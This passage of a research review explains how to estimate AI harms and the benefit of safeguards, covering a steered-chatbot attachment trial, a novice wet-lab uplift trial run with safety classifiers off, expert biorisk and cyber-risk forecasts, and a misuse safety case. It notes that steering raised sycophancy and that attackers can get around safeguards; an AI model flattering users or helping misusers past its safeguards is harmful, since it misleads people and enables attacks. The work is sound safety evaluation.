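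Written instructions to be friendlier would have been simpler than steering, but they give less control. One unit of d raised the trait by 2.39 points on a ten-point scale, while equivalent written instructions raised it by 1.83 points in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.78 in GPT-4o. Users can also override written instructions by asking for a different manner. When simulated users did this, the scores of instructed models dropped by 3.9 to 4.5 points, while those of a model steered at ±1.5 moved by less than 0.25. The unsteered model's scores changed about as much as those of the instructed models. The dose of 0 is therefore less reliable than the others, and the main analysis compares positive multipliers with negative ones.

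In a calibration study, 297 people rated conversations on scales such as cold to warm and tool to friend. Ratings of relationship-seeking rose linearly with the multiplier, and the model's coherence showed no significant linear trend. Coherence needed checking because strong steering can turn a model's answers into gibberish, as it did in Nadaf's experiment. The researchers then limited the trials to multipliers between −1 and +1.

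Steering changed at least one other trait, sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear), which rose from 36.9% at a multiplier of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. The trials therefore measured the combined effect of friendliness and sycophancy, and a safety measure that reduced only one of them might have a different effect.

### Four weeks of conversation

In the main trial, Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five multipliers (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1), about 400 to each. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised the topic (personal matters or UK policy) and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

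The main measure of attachment was separation distress. Each week, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over. The table compares participants in the four-week trial who used a relationship-seeking model (positive multiplier) with those who used a relationship-avoiding one (negative multiplier).

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 points |
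| How helpful it was | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Separation distress | +6.0 points |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 points |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

In the first session, participants rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth they rated them only 4 points higher. Over the same month, separation distress grew by about 2 points a week on average, and faster at higher multipliers. Most of the growth came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access.

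Repetition is therefore a second dimension of the dose. After a single session, the trait had no detectable effect on people's intention to seek AI companionship a month later. A developer that tested a safety measure only in single sessions could have concluded that the trait had no such effect to reduce. But comparing the two trials gives weaker evidence than comparing groups within each trial, because the researchers did not randomly assign people between the trials.

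### A curve that peaks in the middle

Kirk and colleagues compared straight lines, quadratic curves and cubic curves. For engagement and attachment they used a cubic:

f(d) = c + b₁d + b₂d² + b₃d³

In both cases b₁ was positive and b₂ and b₃ were negative. Near zero the first term is the largest, so the response rises with the dose. At higher doses the two negative terms grow faster than the first, and the response falls. Of the five multipliers, +0.5 produced the most engagement, the most attachment and the strongest demand for future companionship. At +1 people liked the chatbot less and became less attached to it. The researchers compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human.

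The shape of the curve depends on which response is measured. Belief that AI systems are actually conscious rose linearly with the dose. At the end of the four weeks, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. This rate was highest for moderately warm models, but it was also raised at −1, the coldest setting. A developer who used goodbyes to measure attachment might conclude that making a cold model colder was harmful.

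Fitting a curve with four constants to only five doses leaves little data to check its shape against. In the trial, attachment was higher at 0.5 than at 1, but nobody received a dose of 0.4 or 0.7, so the trial cannot show whether the true peak is at either of those doses.

### Placing released models on the curve

To use the curve for a commercial chatbot, an analyst has to know which multiplier the chatbot corresponds to. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 test prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and to the steered Llama at all five multipliers. GPT-4.1 then scored every reply for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. They matched each released model to the multiplier at which the steered Llama would get the same score. If the steered Llama scored 5 at a multiplier of 0 and 6 at 0.5 (invented figures), a released model with a score of 5.5 would correspond to a multiplier of about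 0.25. The median model released in 2025 corresponded to 0.28, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.39.

The transfer assumption here is that two models with the same score affect their users in the same way. If this holds, a developer can score a model before and after a safety measure, convert both scores into multipliers, and read the change in attachment off the curve.

The median model's d may have risen since it was 0.28. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year between 2023 and 2025. If one unit of d equals 2.39 points, as in the comparison with written instructions, the median model's d was rising by about 0.4 a year and would take about seven months to go from 0.28 to 0.5. This estimate is rough because the yearly rise and the conversion come from different judges and prompts, and the trend may not have continued.

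### Reading off the effect of a safety measure

An invented curve for separation distress shows how the calculation works. It has the signs that Kirk and colleagues report, a peak at 0.5, and an average gap of 6 points between positive and negative multipliers:

f(d) = 45 + 7d − 4d² − 4d³

| Multiplier | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation distress | 38 | 41 | 45 | 46.6 | 47 | 44 |

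If a developer trains a typical 2025 model to be less friendly, moving it from 0.28 to 0 lowers distress by 1.6 points, and moving it to −0.5 lowers distress by 5.6 points. The uncertainty about the starting point matters little. If the model starts at 0.22, moving it to 0 lowers distress by 1.3 points, and if it starts at 0.39, by 1.9 points.

The same kind of training can backfire for a model that starts at +1. Halving the trait to +0.5 raises distress from 44 to 47, because people find the chatbot off-putting at +1 but like it at +0.5. Anyone who measured only the dose would report that the training had halved the problem. To bring distress below 44, the developer would have to lower the multiplier below −0.13.

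The size of these effects depends on the exact coefficients. The curve 45 + 4.75d − 4d² − d³ has the same signs, the same peak and the same average gap, but moving from +1 to +0.5 on it raises distress by 1.5 points, half as much as before. Cubic curves are also unreliable outside the tested range. At a multiplier of 1.5, the first curve gives a distress of 33, which is lower than for the coldest model in the trial, and there is no evidence for that.

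Because the curve bends, estimating distress from users' average dose can again give the wrong answer. If half of them use a model at 0 and half use one at +1, their average distress is 44.5, well below the 47 that the curve gives at the average dose of 0.5.

### How far the attachment curve can be trusted

The curve comes from one base model, which is much weaker than current models. A more capable model might make the same degree of warmth more convincing, which could move the peak. The researchers suggest that the aversion at +1 comes from violated expectations. If so, the peak might also move as people get used to friendly chatbots.

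The released models' positions on the curve depend on a single AI judge, GPT-4.1. The human raters in the calibration study saw only the steered Llama, so their ratings don't show whether GPT-4.1 scored the 100 released models correctly. GPT-4.1 also scored only one reply per prompt, while attachment developed over weeks. A stronger test would be a small trial with two or three released models to check whether attachment matches the curve's predictions.

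The participants were British adults paid to chat for a few minutes a day. People who seek out an AI companion and talk to it for hours could respond quite differently, and they are the users a developer would worry about most.

Attachment is also only a stand-in for harm. Participants filled in standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness and wellbeing, which showed no measurable effect of relationship-seeking on their emotional health. The interval of −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations is narrow enough to rule out all but small average effects over four weeks. A measure that reduced the trait would therefore have had almost no average benefit for emotional health over that period. A trial of this kind could still miss rare but severe harm. If a chatbot drove one user in 1,000 into a crisis, a group of 400 would have about a two-in-three chance of containing no such user.

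Kirk and colleagues also report an outcome between attachment and harm. About 23% of participants liked the chatbot less over time while their separation distress grew, a pattern that resembles dependency. The researchers estimate one extra case for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, and one for every 11 if the conversations were also about personal matters. They classified people only by whether each trend went up or down, and they grouped +0.5 with +1, so the estimates don't reflect the peak in the curve.

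OpenAI reported a fall of about 80% in undesired replies on emotional reliance. That figure can't be entered directly into the attachment curve, because OpenAI counted replies that broke its guidelines, while the dose in the curve is relationship-seeking.

### A laboratory trial with two doses

In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks attempting five biology tasks that together modelled part of a virology workflow. The researchers assigned 76 of them at random to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous content) switched off. Staff gave no technical guidance, and the assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

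The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did. The risk ratio was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI access more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by three quarters. Most experts had expected a clearer benefit.

The trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

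The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI access makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there is an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked. These results make a modest benefit more likely than none, but the researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished. Confirming a 1.42-fold increase from a base of 6.6% by counting completions would take about 1,500 people in each group, some 20 times as many as this trial had.

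Multiplying the factor of 1.42 across tasks would overstate the effect. Three tasks in a row would give 1.42³, or about 2.9, but the same statistical model puts the effect on the whole core sequence at 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. This is probably because the same able participants tend to succeed at several tasks.

Hong and colleagues also looked for a dose-response relationship within the AI group. They could analyse only cell culture, the one task with enough successes, and found that people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at it. They say this argues against a simple dose-response relationship, but that conclusion seems too strong. The odds ratio for heavier use was 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, which is compatible with a substantial benefit. Participants also chose how much to use the models, and those who were struggling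 may well have asked for more help, which would hide a benefit.

### What two doses imply for later models

A trial that compares having AI with not having it does not provide a unit for the dose. An analyst can call the internet group 0 and the AI group 1, but cannot tell from the trial whether a 2026 model counts as 1.5 or 5. Kirk and colleagues solved this problem by scoring released models on the same scale as the steered model, but the laboratory trial has no such scale.

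Even if the dose were known, the prediction would be imprecise. Suppose a later model provides twice as much help as the mid-2025 models. If the risk ratio rises in a straight line from 1 with no help to 1.42 with the mid-2025 models, it reaches 1.84 at the doubled dose. If it rises exponentially, it reaches 2.02. Repeating both calculations with the ends of the interval gives risk ratios from about 0.5 to 6.9, so the statistical error matters more here than the choice of curve.

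Tests of several models on one task would give more points on the curve. The review by Vaccaro and colleagues lists such results from Anthropic for a virus-reconstruction task. Scores with AI were 1.32 times scores without it for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.82 times for Opus 4 and 1.97 times for Opus 4.5. This looks like a rising curve that begins to flatten, but the review gives no sample sizes for these figures. For another task, drafting plans to acquire a bioweapon, it lists a ratio of 2.1 from the study published with Sonnet 3.7 and 1.5 for the same model in a later study. That difference is almost as large as the rise from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4.5 on the virus task.

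The outcome a trial measures matters as much as the dose. Scale Labs, a partner in the study *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with AI consistently beat an internet-only group at tasks done on a computer, and beat trained experts on several benchmarks. An analyst who fitted a curve to those results could greatly overestimate how much AI helps the same people at a laboratory bench.

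The success rate without AI may stay useful for longer than the estimate of uplift, because it doesn't depend on any AI model. METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation where one of the trial's authors works, similarly says that people used to disagree about what novices could do on their own, and that having a baseline will make future results easier to interpret. The baseline isn't needed to calculate the potential impact fraction, but it is needed to estimate residual risk. With five successes among 76 people, it is still uncertain, at roughly 3% to 15%.

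### What two doses imply for safeguards

The trial can put a rough limit on what a safeguard could achieve, although it did not test one. The AI group had models without safety classifiers, while the internet group had no AI, as if a perfect safeguard had refused every request and no other model were available. On a typical task, moving everyone from the AI group's conditions to the internet group's would remove (1.42 − 1)/1.42, or about 30%, of the successes. The interval runs from −35% (an increase in successes) to 62%.

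Real safeguards block only some requests, and the effect of a partial reduction in help depends on the shape of the curve between the two points. A filter that halves the help users get removes about 15% of the successes if the curve is a straight line, the full 30% if users need more than half of the help to benefit at all, and almost none if a little help is nearly as good as a lot.

Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Novices may learn to use AI better, and other companies may build tools that make the models more useful. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image, although they could have used photographs to ask what had gone wrong. METR adds that researchers do not yet know whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects.

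There seems to be no published randomised laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models. METR proposes running one about every six months and using the results to check the cheaper benchmark tests that developers run in between. This would work only for models that a developer can still restrict after release, which excludes those whose weights anyone can download. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, but most of the costs are fixed, and METR says that adding another model is straightforward once the participants are there. Each extra group would still need enough people for some of them to succeed. For estimating the benefit of safeguards, the most useful addition would probably be a third group using the same models with the classifiers switched on, because it would provide a measured point between the existing two.

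## Curves built from expert judgement

Some harms, such as an epidemic caused with a chatbot's help, are too rare to appear in trials or usage records. Analysts have no data to fit a curve to, so they ask experts to estimate points on the curve. The analysts describe a level of AI capability, such as enabling one in ten untrained people to make a virus, and ask how likely the harm would be in a given year if AI reached that level. They repeat the question for other levels, and then ask it again with a safety measure in place.

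If H is the harm, c the capability and m the safety measure, the answers trace two curves:

without the measure: P(H | c)

with the measure: P(H | c, m)

The vertical bar means "given that". The gap between the curves at a given capability is the experts' estimate of the measure's effect. Experts can answer such questions about systems that do not exist yet and so cannot be put through a trial, but most of their answers are impossible to check.

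### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then asked how that probability would change under 13 hypothetical AI capabilities and, for some of these, with mitigations.

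| Condition | Median expert forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables 50% of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both mitigations | 0.4% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the two mitigations. In the first, AI companies would keep the weights of their leading models private and protect the models against jailbreaks. In the second, companies that make synthetic DNA would have to screen their customers and orders.

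The 0.4% should be compared with the 1.25%, because the 1.5% belongs to a different scenario. On these medians, the mitigations remove 68% of the total risk and 89% of the increase due to AI. The second figure probably overstates the effect of the AI safeguards, because DNA screening would also stop some attackers who never use AI, and so lower the 0.3% baseline. If screening lowered the baseline to 0.2%, 0.2 points of AI-related risk would remain, not 0.1. Because the 0.4% reflects both mitigations together, an AI company cannot attribute the whole reduction to its own safeguards.

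The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3, now an old model, had matched the virologists by April 2025. Most participants had expected AI to do so only after 2030.

### A curve from hypothetical trial results

The institute later surveyed 77 people before the results of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues were out, asking them to predict what share of novices would complete all three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the predictions in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

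| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

A success rate of 27% would have meant about 21 successes in the AI group, but there were four, so chance cannot explain the forecasting error. The forecasters' medians imply that AI would make success 2.3 times as likely, which is below the upper limit of 2.62 in the trial's interval for that ratio. The trial therefore showed that novices struggle more than the forecasters thought, but did not quite rule out the relative benefit they expected. The superforecasters were more accurate than the virologists, but this is weak evidence about whom to ask, because it comes from one trial and the differences between the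 groups were not statistically significant.

The same people forecast the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cost $1 trillion. Their median forecast was 0.3%, but a quarter of them gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more, so the quartiles differed by a factor of 200. Among the 65 who answered again after learning the trial's result, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

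Parry and colleagues also asked for forecasts that can serve as a dose-response curve. They told participants to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models, in which about 5% of novices still succeed with the internet alone. The dose is the success rate in the AI group, and the response is the outbreak risk in 2028.

| Success rate with AI | Median outbreak risk | Fitted straight line |
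|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 0.28% |
| 25% | 0.7% | 0.73% |
| 50% | 1.3% | 1.29% |

The three points lie almost exactly on the line

risk = 0.17 + 0.022 × success rate

with both quantities in percent. The slope means that ten more successes per hundred novices add about 0.22 percentage points to the yearly risk, or one extra outbreak every 450 years or so.

The intercept of 0.17% is the risk that would remain if no novice in the AI group succeeded. This risk presumably comes from causes that have little to do with novices, such as accidents in professional laboratories, which the forecasters' definition of an outbreak includes. Nobody forecast this point, and the published medians are rounded, so the intercept could be anywhere from 0.13% to 0.25%. No AI safeguard could lower the risk to the intercept, because even a perfect one would leave novices with the internet, where 5% of them succeed.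 The lowest risk a safeguard could achieve on this curve is about 0.3%.

This background risk makes the curve much flatter than a proportional one. A measure that cut novices' success from 25% to 5% would remove 80% of the risk if risk were proportional to success, but only 57% on the forecasters' curve. The median at each point may come from a different forecaster, so the curve might not describe any single forecaster's view.

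The choice of dose matters more than the shape of the curve. By mid-2025, AI had matched the virologists on the troubleshooting test, which the first survey associates with a yearly risk of 1.5%. With models of the same generation, the success rate in the laboratory trial was about 5%, which the second survey associates with a yearly risk of 0.3%. The surveys used somewhat different panels and definitions of an outbreak, but those differences do not easily explain a fivefold gap. The first panel underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test, and the second overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory. If experts wrongly expect test scores and practical help to improve together, a curve based on the test will overstate the risk.

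### Why a conditional forecast is not the effect of a safeguard

A safeguard that brings novices' success from 25% down to 5% would not necessarily lower the outbreak risk from 0.7% to 0.3%, even though those are the curve's values at the two success rates. The participants forecast the risk after learning that a trial had found 25%, and such a result is also evidence of other changes that tend to accompany it. If newer models help novices that much, AI progress has probably been fast in general, and skilled terrorists and state programmes may have benefited too. A safeguard that stops novices from getting help would not reverse that progress or its benefits to those other groups.

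Statisticians write the forecast as P(H | s), where s is the success rate, and the risk if somebody sets the success rate to s as P(H | do(s)). The developer needs the difference between two values of P(H | do(s)). An invented example shows how much the forecast and the risk under intervention can differ. Suppose AI progress is either fast or slow, and a trial result of 25% makes fast progress 90% likely, while a result of 5% makes it 10% likely. Three forecasters disagree about where the danger comes from.

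| In percentage points of yearly risk | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Forecaster C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background risk | 0.30 | 0.275 | 0.25 |
| Added by fast progress through other routes | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Added by novices' skill when 25% succeed | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Forecast after a trial result of 5% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Forecast after a trial result of 25% | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Benefit of returning novices to 5% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

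For forecaster B, for example, the risk after a result of 25% is 0.275 + 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.70. All three forecasters give the same two survey answers, which match the published medians, but the safeguard removes more than half of the risk according to A and none of it according to C. More forecasters or a narrower spread would not help tell the three apart.

The first survey has the same weakness. Its questions were about test results being achieved in early 2026, years before most of the experts expected them. To imagine such results so early, an expert more or less has to imagine faster progress in general.

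The error can also go the other way. Participants may have assumed that a result of 25% would alarm governments into tightening DNA screening. The 0.7% would then already include the effect of tighter screening, and the curve would understate the danger of the novices' skill.

Using the trial-based curve for safeguards is also a problem because the imagined repeat, like the original trial, would test models with their safety classifiers switched off. A safeguard would change what attackers can get in practice but leave the trial result at 25%. The forecasters presumably allowed for the safeguards they expect companies to have in 2028, so an analyst who moves down the curve to represent those safeguards counts them twice.

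The objection is much weaker when the question holds capability fixed and changes only the safeguard, as in the first survey's comparison of 1.25% with 0.4%. Both forecasts assume that AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, so anything this implies about AI progress applies to both. But the lower forecast is also conditional on the mitigations being in place, which can bias the comparison. Major economies that require DNA screening may also take biosecurity more seriously in other ways, which would exaggerate the benefit of the mitigations. The comparison would understate that benefit if governments were more likely to act after a near-disaster.

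The conditional forecast and the causal effect coincide when the condition tells the forecaster nothing new about any other cause of the harm. Survey designers can get closer to this by asking about a specific action ("suppose a court unexpectedly orders the company to install this filter, and nothing else changes"). They can also name the suspected common cause and ask about each of its values separately. Where z stands for fast or slow progress,

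P(H | do(s)) = Σ_z P(H | s, z) × P(z)

provided that z covers every common cause. The weights P(z) stay the same for every s, whereas in the ordinary forecast they shift with the trial result. Asked about fast and slow progress separately, forecasters A, B and C would reveal benefits of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.

The plain conditional forecast is the right one for some decisions. For example, a health ministry that has seen a trial result of 25% and is deciding how many vaccines to stockpile should use 0.7%, because it needs to know the total risk, regardless of how much comes from novices.

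Another answer to the objection is to write down the causal chain and ask experts about its links. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, does this for epidemics started by lone attackers. His model includes the number of people with various levels of training, the share who could make a virus, the share who would be stopped, the share who would try each year, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths. He estimates that if AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped with planning attacks, the yearly probability of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% (90% interval 0.02–1.4%) to 1.0% (0.15–13%). Eleven reviewers gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%.

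To add a safeguard to such a model, the analyst has to specify which links it changes. Righetti's AI scenario, for example, also doubles the share of science graduates who would try. Someone estimating the benefit of a filter on laboratory advice would have to decide whether the filter brings that share back down, and a critic could dispute the decision.

### SaferAI's six steps

The research organisation SaferAI has developed the most detailed procedure for estimating harm from test scores using expert judgement. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure in six steps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), by much the same team, applies it to cyberattacks.

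The first step is to choose scenarios, each of which combines a type of attacker, a target and a method. The cyber study covers nine, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. In the second step, the analysts break each scenario into factors:

yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

They split the probability of success further by tactic, using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking tactics. The attacker must succeed at every tactic in the scenario, so the overall probability is the product of the probabilities for each tactic, each conditional on success at the one before.

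The third step is to use incident reports, historical rates and expert review to estimate every factor for a world without useful AI. To check whether reviewers were paying attention, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified 3 of the 12 probabilities they sent to one expert, who objected to all three.

Next, the analysts choose the dose, which they call a key risk indicator. For the cyber study they used two benchmarks of 40 tasks each, Cybench (hacking puzzles from competitions) and BountyBench (real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards). They ranked the tasks by difficulty and defined the dose as the hardest task that a model can solve more than nine times out of ten.

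In the fifth step, experts look at about five tasks of rising difficulty. For each one, they might estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to the AI would be to develop this type of malware if that task were the hardest the AI could solve. The analysts interpolate between these estimates to produce the curve. Earlier in 2025, a team led by Murray had tested the idea on a smaller scale by linking Cybench to a single risk factor.

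The experts follow the IDEA procedure, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert answers alone, discusses the estimates with the others, and then gives a revised answer in private. For every question, an expert states the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and a degree of confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. The work is slow because a ransomware scenario with ten factors and five tasks requires 50 such estimates from each expert in each round. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts to find nine who would take part.

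The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. The analysts first turn each expert's estimates into probability distributions for the factors. A computer then picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and calculates the yearly harm. It repeats this many times. The results form a distribution of yearly harm, from which the analysts can read off a mean or the chance of exceeding a given loss.

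These distributions describe the experts' uncertainty about the average harm, not how much harm varies from year to year. Murray and colleagues warn that the method probably underestimates risks dominated by rare, extreme losses, and recommend modelling those risks separately.

The wording of the fifth step raises the problem of conditional forecasts again. Experts are told to infer what broader abilities an AI would have if it could solve the task. That is sensible for predicting the risk from a new, more capable model. But if a developer trains a model to forget how to exploit one class of software flaw, and its score drops from the fourth task to the second, its broader abilities may hardly have changed, in which case the experts' estimate of harm for the second task would be too low.

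### Estimates for nine kinds of cyberattack

Murray and colleagues compared three levels of AI: none, the best models of late 2025, and a hypothetical model that solves every task in both benchmarks. The late-2025 models raised the estimated yearly harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. The hypothetical model raised it considerably further. None of the four factors consistently accounted for the increase, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. The researchers call the figures illustrative and advise against using them for decisions.

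One reason for caution is that human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other eight, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the estimates, prompted to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists, and one human expert checked them for implausible values.

In the ransomware scenario, where both kinds of estimate exist, the language model's probabilities differed from the human experts' by less than 6% on average and never by more than 15%. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. The risk model multiplies these factors, so the gaps compound. If the language model's estimates of attackers, attempts and damage were each 60% lower than the human ones, the product would be about a sixteenth as large. The human experts predicted much larger increases in total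 harm than the language model did, in some places more than ten times as large.

Nobody knows the true values, so this does not show that the humans were right. One of them gave an estimate that was a third of the no-AI baseline printed in the question, and another gave the same answer for the easiest and hardest tasks. The language model made a different kind of mistake, sometimes predicting less harm from an AI that could solve harder tasks. Its five personas agreed with one another more than the nine humans did, but this may only be because the personas were similar.

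The two scenarios in which AI seemed to reduce harm, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, are partly a product of how the language model expressed uncertainty. Murray and colleagues calculate the mean of a quantity from its lowest value a, its most likely value m and its highest value b:

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose an estimator says that damage per attack without AI is most likely $1 million but could be anything from zero to $20 million, with a mean of $4 million. The estimator then says that damage with AI is most likely $1.5 million and between $1 million and $2 million, with a mean of $1.5 million. The best guess has risen by half, but the mean has fallen by more than 60% because the estimator left out the long upper tail. Murray and colleagues found this narrowing in both scenarios, and the rationales included claims that current AI tools would hinder skilled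 attackers. An analyst estimating the effect of a safeguard could make the same mistake and report a large benefit only because the experts gave narrower ranges the second time.

### Where a safeguard enters the model

The cyber estimates assume that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities. Murray and colleagues suggest that a safeguard could be represented by an extra factor, the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. They left this factor out because determined attackers could still get around the safeguards of leading models.

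The factor has to multiply the harm that AI adds, not the total, because an attacker whom the chatbot refuses can still attack without it:

harm with the safeguard = harm without AI + access × (harm with full access − harm without AI)

In an invented scenario, 100 ransomware groups each make 20 attempts a year without AI, succeed 5% of the time and cause $200,000 of damage per success, or $20 million in total. With full access to AI, 120 groups each make 30 attempts a year, succeed 8% of the time and cause $250,000 of damage per success, or $72 million in total. If a safeguard reduces the probability of access to 0.3, the expected harm is 20 + 0.3 × 52 = $35.6 million, a reduction of 51%. Multiplying the whole $72 million by 0.3 would give a reduction of 70%, which is too high because it also scales down the $20 million of harm that occurs without AI.

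Using a single access probability also assumes that the attackers who get through are typical. Suppose that a quarter of the groups are skilled, that they account for three quarters of the added harm, and that they get access 90% of the time, compared with 10% for the rest. The average probability of access is still 0.3, but 70% of the added harm remains. Total harm is then $56.4 million, only 22% less than without the safeguard. Asking experts for the access probability of each type of attacker would account for this difference, but it would require more questions.

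Other safety measures apply to other factors in the product. Account bans might lower the number of attempts, and early warnings to victims might lower the damage. Splitting the estimate into factors lets an expert judge one such change without estimating its effect on total losses. But the changes may not be independent, because a group banned from one service may make fewer attempts and choose richer targets.

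### Combining experts who disagree

When forecasts differ by a factor of 200, the method of combining them can matter as much as the forecasts themselves. For example, if three experts gave estimates of 0.005%, 0.3% and 1% (the lower quartile, median and upper quartile from the second biorisk survey), their median would be 0.3%, their arithmetic mean 0.44%, and their geometric mean (the cube root of the product) 0.11%.

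The arithmetic mean has the clearest justification for calculating expected harm, because if each expert is equally likely to be right, the overall probability is the average of their three estimates. But one reckless answer can dominate it. The median limits the effect of such answers, but also of a well-founded warning from a minority. Estimates ten times higher or ten times lower shift the geometric mean by the same factor, up or down, but a single answer of zero makes it zero.

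For a safety measure, the choice can change the apparent benefit completely. Suppose three experts give these yearly risks:

| | Before the measure | After the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Expert 2 | 1% | 0.4% |
| Expert 3 | 10% | 9% |
| Median | 1% | 0.4% |
| Arithmetic mean | 3.7% | 3.15% |

The reduction is 60% using medians and 15% using means. Expert 3 thinks the danger is great and the measure nearly useless, and taking the median discards that opinion. The biorisk surveys report medians, so the fall from 1.25% to 0.4% could hide a similar disagreement. Analysts should at least calculate each expert's before-and-after difference and show how those differences vary.

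When a model multiplies several factors, the result also depends on whether the analyst averages the experts' estimates before or after multiplying. Suppose one expert thinks AI leaves attackers, attempts and damage unchanged, and another thinks it triples all three. The first expert's estimates multiply the total by 1 and the second's by 27, for an average of 14. If the analyst averages each factor first, every factor doubles and the total is multiplied by only 8. SaferAI's simulation avoids averaging each factor separately by drawing all factors from one expert at a time. This preserves the correlation between factors, since a person who is pessimistic about one tends to be pessimistic about others.

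SaferAI also weights all experts equally. Based on its evidence, giving more weight to confident experts would be a poor alternative. Murray and colleagues checked whether the nine cyber experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group average. The correlation averaged 0.38 and was as low as 0.08 for one expert, so a narrow range was not a reliable sign even that an expert agreed with the group.

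There is good evidence that pooling judgements improves ordinary forecasts. In *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* (Sell, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2021), 562 volunteers answered 61 questions about outbreaks of 19 diseases over 15 months, and their combined forecasts were more accurate than any individual's. In *Short-term leprosy forecasting from an expert opinion survey*, individual experts gave ranges that were too narrow and sometimes did badly, while the group did about as well as simple statistical models. But these were short-term questions about diseases with a long record of cases, and the leprosy study deliberately left out forecasts that depend on a change of policy.

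Pooling forecasts cancels errors only when some forecasts are too high and others too low. Before the laboratory trial, the median forecast was too high in every group of forecasters, so no average of those medians would have come close to 5.2%. Agreement among forecasters is also weak evidence that they are right. When Parry and colleagues repeated their survey, the outbreak forecasts covered a much narrower range, but by then the participants had seen both the trial's result and one another's answers. They may have converged partly because they learned from the evidence and partly because they moved towards the middle of the group.

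## A full calculation for misuse safeguards: from added effort to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how to calculate expected harm per year from a safeguard test and expert estimates. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a given setting. This one concerns a hypothetical AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm if it answered every request. The assistant's refusals, filters and account bans slow misuse but do not make it impossible. The dose is therefore the time a misuser has to spend, and a larger dose means less harm.

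### The inputs

| Symbol | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| a | Misuse attempts per year | Expert judgement |
| D | Expected damage per success | Expert judgement |
| f_T(t) | Distribution of the time people will spend on an attempt | Expert judgement |
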